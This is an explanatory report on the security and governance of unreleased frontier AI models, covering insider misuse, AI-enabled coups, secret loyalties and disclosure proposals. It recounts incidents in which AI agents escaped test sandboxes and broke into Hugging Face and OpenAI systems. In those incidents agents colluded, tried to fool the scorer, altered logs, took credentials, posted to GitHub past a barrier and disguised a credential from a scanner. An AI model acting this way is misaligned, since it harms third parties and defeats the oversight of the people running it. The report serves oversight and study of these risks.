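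The people who can delay a model mostly answer to the people who want to release it. The board is the main exception, but its effectiveness is limited by the information it receives.

There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI said the team remained. Outsiders can't easily check, because they have little view of the company's internal organisation.

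### How outsiders have rated the promises

The most detailed rating assesses the text of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

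Security against theft, or "containment", is one part of the "risk treatment" score. The median score for risk treatment was 21 per cent, and the best practices combined would have earned 54 per cent. The score also covers protections against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so it does not measure security alone.

The scores measure what companies commit to in writing. A developer would score well for a detailed framework even if it ignored it, and excellent security would not make up for a vague one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also assess only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

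Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34 per cent before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the score no longer describes the current version. The new version might not score higher. It adds regular risk reports and a route to outside review, but moves the most demanding security measures from commitments to recommendations. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that commitments sometimes weakened between versions, and that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

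They also found that companies mostly offered research directions rather than measures against a model that escapes control. OpenAI's monitoring and network rules of August 2026 are much more concrete. The criticism of discretionary wording still applies, because OpenAI wrote in its November account that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

An outsider would need to inspect or attack a company's systems to rate their actual security. Even the estimate of real practice in the talk *Security* was not based on any public information.

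### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic had two leaks in March 2026, neither of which required a break-in. Fortune reported late that month that the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet made public. The company blamed human error in setting up the system that manages its website. The files revealed that the model existed and what Anthropic thought of it, but did not contain its weights.

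A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work on a user's software. A new release included a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of the original code. Anthropic blamed a packaging error and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The code shows how Anthropic instructs Claude and connects it to tools, but it does not contain the model, so a reader could not run Claude without access to Anthropic's servers.

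The ASL-3 security standard would not have covered either leak, because it protects weights. Some of the wider controls that Anthropic listed in 2024 come closer to covering them. One was to keep records proving where each software package came from, which helps detect packages that an attacker has altered. Such records would not have revealed the fault in the Claude Code release, because the package did come from Anthropic, which had included something in it by mistake.

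Both leaks fall in the same category as the theft of research methods and other company knowledge, for which Anthropic has made no promise comparable to ASL-3. They are weak evidence about the security of the weights, which Anthropic protects with much stricter controls than its website. But they do show that a company that takes security seriously can still miss ordinary mistakes, and the controls on the weights also depend on people setting them up correctly.

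### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

The more serious failure involved access to the model itself. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model's release because it could find and exploit software flaws.

According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access. The group used that access and guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

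Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had reached beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Nobody has suggested that the group that reportedly gained access obtained the weights. They could ask the model questions, and Anthropic could stop them by closing off their access. A few people could have collected only a small fraction of the answers that a large distillation campaign collects.

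ASL-3's security measures would not have covered this incident, since nobody stole the weights. Its deployment measures are more relevant because they include controls on which users are exempt from the normal filters. Those controls help Anthropic choose trustworthy organisations, but they do much less to stop someone at one of those organisations, or at a contractor, from sharing access with friends.

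Perhaps the most worrying detail is that the group reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement suggests that it may have learned of them from the press. Attackers targeting a bank or a power company would have had more reason to hide and would not have told a journalist.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty with outside testers. When it tightened its rules for Astra in August, it promised to give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. Each partner can decide how many of these recommendations to follow, whereas OpenAI's own staff must follow its rules. A restricted release is therefore likely to be only as secure as the least careful organisation with access.

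## Misuse by people with inside access

Internal misuse happens when someone with authorised access to a model uses it for a purpose the company forbids. For example, an engineer might use the model at work to break into a former employer's network. This differs from theft, such as copying the weights to sell them, because the model stays on the company's computers. Limits on outgoing data therefore do little to prevent internal misuse.

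Internal misuse and theft can overlap. Transformer points out that a malicious insider could get a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government.

### Four kinds of insider

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on secret tampering with AI models, lists ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign state as motives for insiders. Insiders have legitimate access and know the company's systems, but each is limited by their own access and expertise. A junior engineer is much more limited than a chief executive, so companies need different safeguards for different insiders.

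| Insider | Main advantage | Most useful safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lone employee | Legitimate access and colleagues' trust | Narrow permissions, a second person's approval, monitoring |
| Contractor | Access from computers the AI company may not control | Short-lived accounts, monitoring by the AI company itself |
| Infiltrated agent | A state's money, patience and technical help | Vetting, and dividing up access so that one recruit can't do much |
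| Company leader | Power to approve requests, change rules and dismiss people who object | Checks by people the leader can't dismiss |

An outsider can also pose as an insider by taking over an employee's account. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026. They reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. Vetting employees does not prevent this, because the account holders may be honest.

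### What inside access adds

Customers get a model that refuses many harmful requests, and the company can close their accounts. Some employees can instead use a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse such requests. This access weakens one of the limits described in *AI Integrity*, because the model can supply expertise that an insider lacks. A resentful employee who knows nothing about hacking could ask it to plan an attack and write the code.

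Employees may also have far more computing power than a customer could afford, so they could run many copies of a model at once.

Some staff can change the model itself, either by training it further to remove its refusals or by altering the version that everyone else uses. Unlike a customer, who controls only their own requests, a researcher who tampers with the model can affect the responses to millions of other people's.

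An internal model connected to company documents is also a very good search tool. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the weights are not in the shared one.

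### The public record

There seems to be no public case of an employee using an unreleased frontier model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. A company could have kept such a case quiet, as it could a theft of weights, and less publicised cases may exist.

A clearer case of an insider tampering with a released product came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed quickly because the result was so strange, but they would have been much less likely to notice a subtle change.

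The best-documented allegation about an internal AI tool concerns Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. They also say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company (Antena 3, *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times).

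Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft, although one prosecutor told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room*.

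If the allegations are true, Alfozan misused an AI tool without needing a helpful-only model. Asking which officials will attend a meeting is an ordinary work question, so there would be no reason for a filter to block it. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, he also used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the recorder. Monitoring his work account would not have detected that research.

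OpenAI also parted ways with three researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nobody has reported that they misused a model. But their case suggests that strict rules on insiders can also affect people who want to warn outsiders about a danger, which is one reason to protect staff who report problems.

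### The argument that a small group could seize power

The most serious internal misuse would be an attempt to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to try.

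"AI-Enabled Coups" is about future systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI that replaces the people whose cooperation a plotter would otherwise need, exclusive access to the strongest models, and models with hidden loyalties. A plotter might not need all three, so refuting one part of the argument doesn't refute the rest.

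Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup could happen but not how likely one is, because they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They think the most plausible plotter starts by seeking much more modest influence.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do these people's jobs while obeying only one leader. Strikes and resignations would then have much less effect.

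The paper supports this with a rough calculation. By one forecast, the largest AI company in 2030 will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI could match a person's abilities with the same amount of computation as a brain, the company could run between one million and 10 billion copies at once. The wide range reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Software also can't replace soldiers without capable robots or drones.

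One objection is that a democracy wouldn't build an army that obeys one person. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened soldier would. Davidson and colleagues reply that a war or an arms race could lead governments to deploy military AI before it is safe. It is also hard to specify when a system should disobey a leader who has legal authority and claims an order is lawful. A plotter might not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

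History supports the claim that coups depend on people's cooperation. The most speculative part of the argument is the projection that AI could replace enough of those people.

### Exclusive access

Rivals with equally strong AI could use it to stop a plotter, but Davidson and colleagues expect access to become more concentrated. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and governments might merge the remaining ones into a single project. Within a company, leaders could restrict dangerous models to a few people, and automated research could replace many of the employees who now need access.

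Competition is the best reason for doubt. Several companies develop frontier models, so a plotter whose model is only a few months ahead may not have a decisive advantage. Davidson and colleagues answer that automated research could make a short lead much more valuable. If AI made research ten times faster at the leading company, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The company could also hide how far ahead it was.

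There is already some evidence for part of this premise. Davidson and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that companies would probably withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public. Anthropic did so a year later with Mythos Preview, though it gave access to many people outside the company. The companies' own figures also suggest that AI is speeding up their research, but they don't show that anyone is close to a tenfold speedup.

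Letting fewer people use a model reduces the risk from lone employees and spies, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a leader misusing it.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests and hasn't disclosed this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties can differ in when the model acts on them and what it does. The model might act only after a password, or whenever it judges that the moment is right. It might take a single planned action, or do anything it thinks would help.

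A model with a simple secret loyalty might insert a particular software flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. A model with a broad one would act more like a spy in the company. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, singles out as especially worrying a model that needs no password and passes its loyalty on to its successors. It argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI can do AI research as well as human experts.

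Researchers have already built simple models with hidden behaviours. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents" that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that go undetected in black-box audits, where the auditor sees only the model's answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test auditing methods. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked directly, and some have secret geopolitical loyalties.

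Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches what users found in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts. The pattern is worrying, but it counts as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it on purpose.

These experiments show that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that an executive could put one into a major model without being caught. Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that this would be very difficult, because the training takes a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. A company can also inspect training data, compare checkpoints and test a model in ways the executive doesn't expect.

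Davidson et al. reply that automation could replace those co-workers. A chief executive could order obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Outside auditors might have weaker models than the company, or too little access to find the hidden loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the basic defence as preventing unauthorised or secret changes to weights, training data and training infrastructure. That defence works much better against an employee than against a leader who controls the infrastructure.

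A coup plotter would face the same uncertainty about the model's loyalties. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. A model with its own goals might then take power for itself. This risk gives a careful leader a good reason not to try, but it wouldn't protect everyone else if a reckless leader tried anyway.

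### An executive asks for an unfiltered model

Suppose a senior executive asks an engineer for a helpful-only version of the company's newest model and enough computing power to run a thousand copies for a month. The executive says only that it is for a confidential project. The engineer has no way to tell whether the project is a secret test of the company's defences, an attack on a rival, or an attempt to give the next model a hidden loyalty.

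Logging would record the request and, if the logs included prompts and answers, what the executive did with the model. This would help only if someone independent read the logs in time. Davidson and colleagues warn that chief executives could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments that use tools might catch the attack on a rival but could miss a conversation in which the executive only asked for a plan.

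Requiring approval from two people would stop the engineer from granting the request alone, but it would work poorly if the executive could fire both approvers. At least one should work outside the executive's chain of command, and both should know what the project is for. The executive could still keep the project secret from everyone else. Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing approval rules for model weights might not apply, because the executive could use the model without directly accessing the weights.

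Published rules for model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, would not stop the original request. Under the constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but the document covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. A helpful-only model wouldn't refuse. The rules could still help later if the executive asked an ordinary coding model to build a hidden loyalty, because that model might refuse, as Davidson and colleagues recommend it should. The engineer could also cite the rules when questioning the request.

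Of these four measures, only a check by the board could overrule a chief executive. It would work best if the company automatically told the board about any executive's request for an unfiltered model and waited for its answer. Directors who relied on management to tell them might hear about a month-long project only after it had finished. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions about safeguards, but that power is of little use if the directors don't know about a request.

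Stix and colleagues propose a more complete system, in which companies would set each person's level of access according to what they need, possibly with security clearances for the highest levels. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise how the company uses its internal models. This would restrain executives only if the access levels applied to them too and they couldn't replace the people enforcing the rules.

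Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards inside a company. They therefore also recommend government oversight and giving several independent organisations access to the same capabilities. Wider access would make it harder for one leader or small group to dominate, but would also give more people a chance to misuse the model, as the contractor in the Mythos Preview incident reportedly did by sharing access with an online group.

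## Unauthorised actions by unreleased models

Keeping a model inside a company limits who can use it, but the model may still be able to reach outside systems. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and some of those models had never been on sale. Neither company had intended the break-ins, and the victims had no say in how the tests were run.

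### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each AI agent had to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

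The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Two models took part. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. The other carried out most of the break-in, and only a small number of OpenAI staff had ever used it. OpenAI at first called this second model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's August technical report described it as a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. A rule requiring companies to test models before release might therefore never have applied to it.

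The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were running the research model.

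### What the agents reached

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

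Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Many developers build on files they download from the site, so tampering could have spread widely. The agents did use public dataset pages to store some of what they had stolen.

The agents also kept stolen credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

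The agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 9 they replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything else had run it. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and keys), including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public connections that may have exposed some internal computers to the internet.

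Some of the agents involved on July 19 ran on a second internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but its later training was different. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. The technical report includes these:

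- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both.
- On June 27, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, staff investigating an outage found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7.
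- On July 8, agents reached the internet again.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

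OpenAI told the public on July 21, eight days after the attack ended but only a day after it made the connection, so most of the delay came from failing to recognise what was happening. Some staff had known for weeks that agents were communicating, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant this was.

OpenAI ended the test, stopped work on the research model's family and locked away its weights. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. The same incident led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August.

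OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built that monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue after receiving an alert.

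### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as any other task.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to generate correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without breaking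 into Hugging Face.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, so most were in both groups.

METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, for most of this analysis, and did not have time to check these classifications in detail. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

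The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

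Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the others could learn from the result. Many of these volunteers had already concluded that they would probably fail, so they may have sacrificed less than it seems. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which models benefited from working together.

### The post on GitHub

OpenAI had already seen an internal model bypass its restrictions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge required participants to submit results on GitHub,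 a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a way past the barriers around it and then posted on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new training method it contained. Six later record-setting submissions cite it. One was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge. The consequences were mild, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

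In another task, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. The company restored limited access after adding monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions, since each step can seem harmless by itself.

OpenAI does not give the date of the GitHub post, but it published its account on July 20, several weeks after access had been restored, so disclosure took at least several weeks. On the same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had learned that persistent models look for ways around barriers, but it had not extended the new kind of monitoring to the ExploitGym tests.

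### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September pause

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, about three months or more before the disclosure. Anthropic attributed the breaches to badly configured tests. In August it reported the pause in outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training described earlier. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

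OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. That version was internal because it was still in training. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within five days. It also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

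News organisations gave different reasons for the pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the September 20 escape, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI disclosed the probing only hours before it announced the pause, so both may have contributed. OpenAI's November account of training in isolated clusters suggests that it had resumed at least some of the paused work or was preparing to.

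### Three explanations

Each of these incidents could have happened because the company set up a test badly, because a model pursued a narrow goal by forbidden means, or because a model was acting against its developer. A company can fix a faulty test, but if a model will break rules to complete a task, the company also has to change the model's training and watch it closely. A model that works against the company is harder still to manage, because it might behave well whenever it expects to be watched.

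The last explanation, that a model is acting against its developer, requires the model to have an aim of its own that conflicts with the company's, such as escaping control or sabotaging research. A willingness to cheat is not enough, even though the agents in the Hugging Face attack plainly acted against OpenAI's wishes and broke into its systems.

| Incident | Faulty set-up | Narrow goal, forbidden means | Acting against the developer |
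| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Contributed | Strong evidence | Little evidence |
| GitHub post | Contributed, through conflicting instructions | Strong evidence | Little evidence |
| Anthropic's breaches | Anthropic's own explanation | Unclear | No public evidence |
| September escape | Unclear | Plausible | No public evidence |

The Hugging Face attack happened partly because the test was badly set up. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the barriers were too weak to stop them. But the instructions allowed only one way of attacking the target, and the agents discussed that rule at length while trying to get around it. A better test would probably have prevented this attack, but the models would still have been willing to break into another company's systems to improve a score.

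That willingness seems to have come partly from training. OpenAI found tasks in which agents had earned rewards after cheating or exploring off-limits parts of the system, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. The research model also trained while agents could already exchange messages without permission. Faults in the training tasks could therefore have taught the model habits that it carried into later tests, which makes it harder to distinguish a faulty set-up from a badly behaved model.

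The best evidence against a deeper conflict with OpenAI is that the agents rarely wrote about deceiving people. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent altered them in small trials, but almost all the reasoning METR found about this concerned the automated scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

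This evidence has gaps. METR's investigation ended with the events of July 13, so it did not cover the more serious break-in at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI's own timeline also links that break-in to the test, since one agent solved its assigned challenge that afternoon, but no outside investigator has published an examination of the break-in. A model's written reasoning may also omit some of what drives its behaviour.

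The model posted to GitHub partly because its instructions conflicted, and a person told to use both Slack and GitHub might reasonably have been confused. But the model should have taken the barrier to mean that it shouldn't post there. Instead, it spent an hour getting past it. When it disguised the credential in the other task, it told the user what it was doing and why, which a model secretly working against the company would be unlikely to do.

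How to interpret Anthropic's breaches depends largely on whether the models recognised that their targets were real. A model that attacks a real company while reasonably believing it is part of the exercise has made a mistake that better test design could prevent, but one that continues after realising the company is real has the same problem as OpenAI's agents. The September escape is consistent with a model seeking help with a task, but too few details are public to say much more.

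The distinction matters less to the victims of these attacks. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but his company still had to rebuild servers and replace stolen credentials.

### The model as a threat to its developer's security

An agent that can obtain credentials inside its developer's network is itself a security threat, even if its task has nothing to do with the weights. It is already inside many of the defences that keep outsiders out, and the company can't vet it as it would an employee. Hundreds of agents can also work together for days without rest.

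An agent could also make theft easier for people. In one test run, agents moved a key that could unlock an OpenAI service to a site outside the company. The agents that broke into OpenAI's cloud systems on July 19 may also have opened some of its internal computers to the internet. A thief who found the key or the opening could have used it, even though the agents had no plan to help one. The GitHub post revealed a research method to outsiders without any theft. The method was minor, but a model working on its developer's most valuable research could reveal something more important in the same way.

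Breaking into another system is still very different from a model copying its own weights. To copy its weights, a model would have to reach where the company stores them, send out a huge amount of data without being stopped, and find computers powerful enough to run the copy. The 731-megabyte file was one of the larger files stolen in the thefts OpenAI described. The weights of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model used earlier would take up 2,000 gigabytes, about 2,700 times as much.

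There seems to be no public report of a frontier model copying its own weights out of its developer's network. In staged tests in 2024, Apollo Research found that some models tried to copy what appeared to be their weights, but there were no real weights to take. OpenAI's technical report describes no such copying in July 2026, though it does not explicitly rule it out. OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage afterwards and began changing their encryption keys. This was a sensible precaution because agents had read so many of OpenAI's secrets, and it is not evidence that they took the weights.

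Like a human administrator, an agent with administrator access might be able to remove the limits on outgoing data. OpenAI says it has added controls to stop AI workloads from changing their own network restrictions.

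## What outsiders can learn about an unreleased model

Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it and publish the results. With an unreleased model, outsiders depend on what people inside the company tell or show them. Information gets out by four main routes:

| Route | What it can reveal | Who learns it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public disclosure | That a model exists, how it scores on tests, and how the company uses and monitors it | Everyone | The company chooses what to publish |
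| Confidential reporting to a government | Discoveries, incidents and risk assessments that could help attackers if published | Officials | The public can't tell whether officials acted on them |
| Outside evaluation | How the model behaves and whether the safeguards around it work | The evaluators, and the public in part | The company usually sets the terms |
| Reports by staff | Problems the company has missed, played down or hidden | Colleagues, officials or journalists | Each person sees only part of the company and may lose their job |

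### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that companies should answer about the models they use for "privileged tasks", which shape the company's own research or infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. The list covers models that are also on sale, which Stix and colleagues exclude from their definition of internal deployment. Including them makes sense because a released model that edits its successor's training code could do as much damage there as an unreleased one.

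The questions fall into four categories. This table gives one from each:

| Category | Question for the company | Benefit of an answer | Risk of an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | What share of the computing power for running models in-house goes to internal models? | Indicates how capable those models may be and how fast the company is automating research | Reveals research strategy, and could push rivals to speed up |
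| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Shows how far a model's mistake or sabotage could spread | Exposes working methods and could attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Gives some assurance, and lets experts point out weaknesses | Could show an attacker, or a misbehaving model, where the gaps are |
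| Governance | Roughly how many employees can use the internal models, and how senior are they? | Helps outsiders judge the risk from insiders and from concentrated power | Could expose sensitive details and embarrass a company with weak rules |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could also wait a short time before revealing which family a new model belongs to. For governance, the public only needs to know how many people have access, and a list of names would help a spy decide whom to bribe.

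They want a new report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models, and at least every 90 days. A fixed schedule suits internal models because they have no release date to prompt a report, and companies may keep training them while staff are using them. If a company won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how would it respond to them?
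- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- How much of the work on its training process do human experts review?

Companies already publish some information about how they handle models before release. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before letting staff use it widely.

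A company could still give false or incomplete answers, and outsiders would have trouble checking them. Charnock and colleagues accept this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use their published statements as a record. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found further incidents involving rogue agents, which they said OpenAI had known about but not disclosed.

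Disclosure rules may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that has not tested its monitors has no bad result to report. Charnock and colleagues ask whether and how a company tested its monitors, which at least reveals when it has not.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 26, 2026). The framework is meant to give the federal government a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

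This is narrower than the list by Charnock and colleagues, but it covers the activity that could most easily speed up without outsiders noticing. It would be most useful if every company had to report the same measure. Nobody can currently compare Anthropic's figures, which cover Claude's share of its code and research, with OpenAI's, which cover computing power.

### METR's study of four companies

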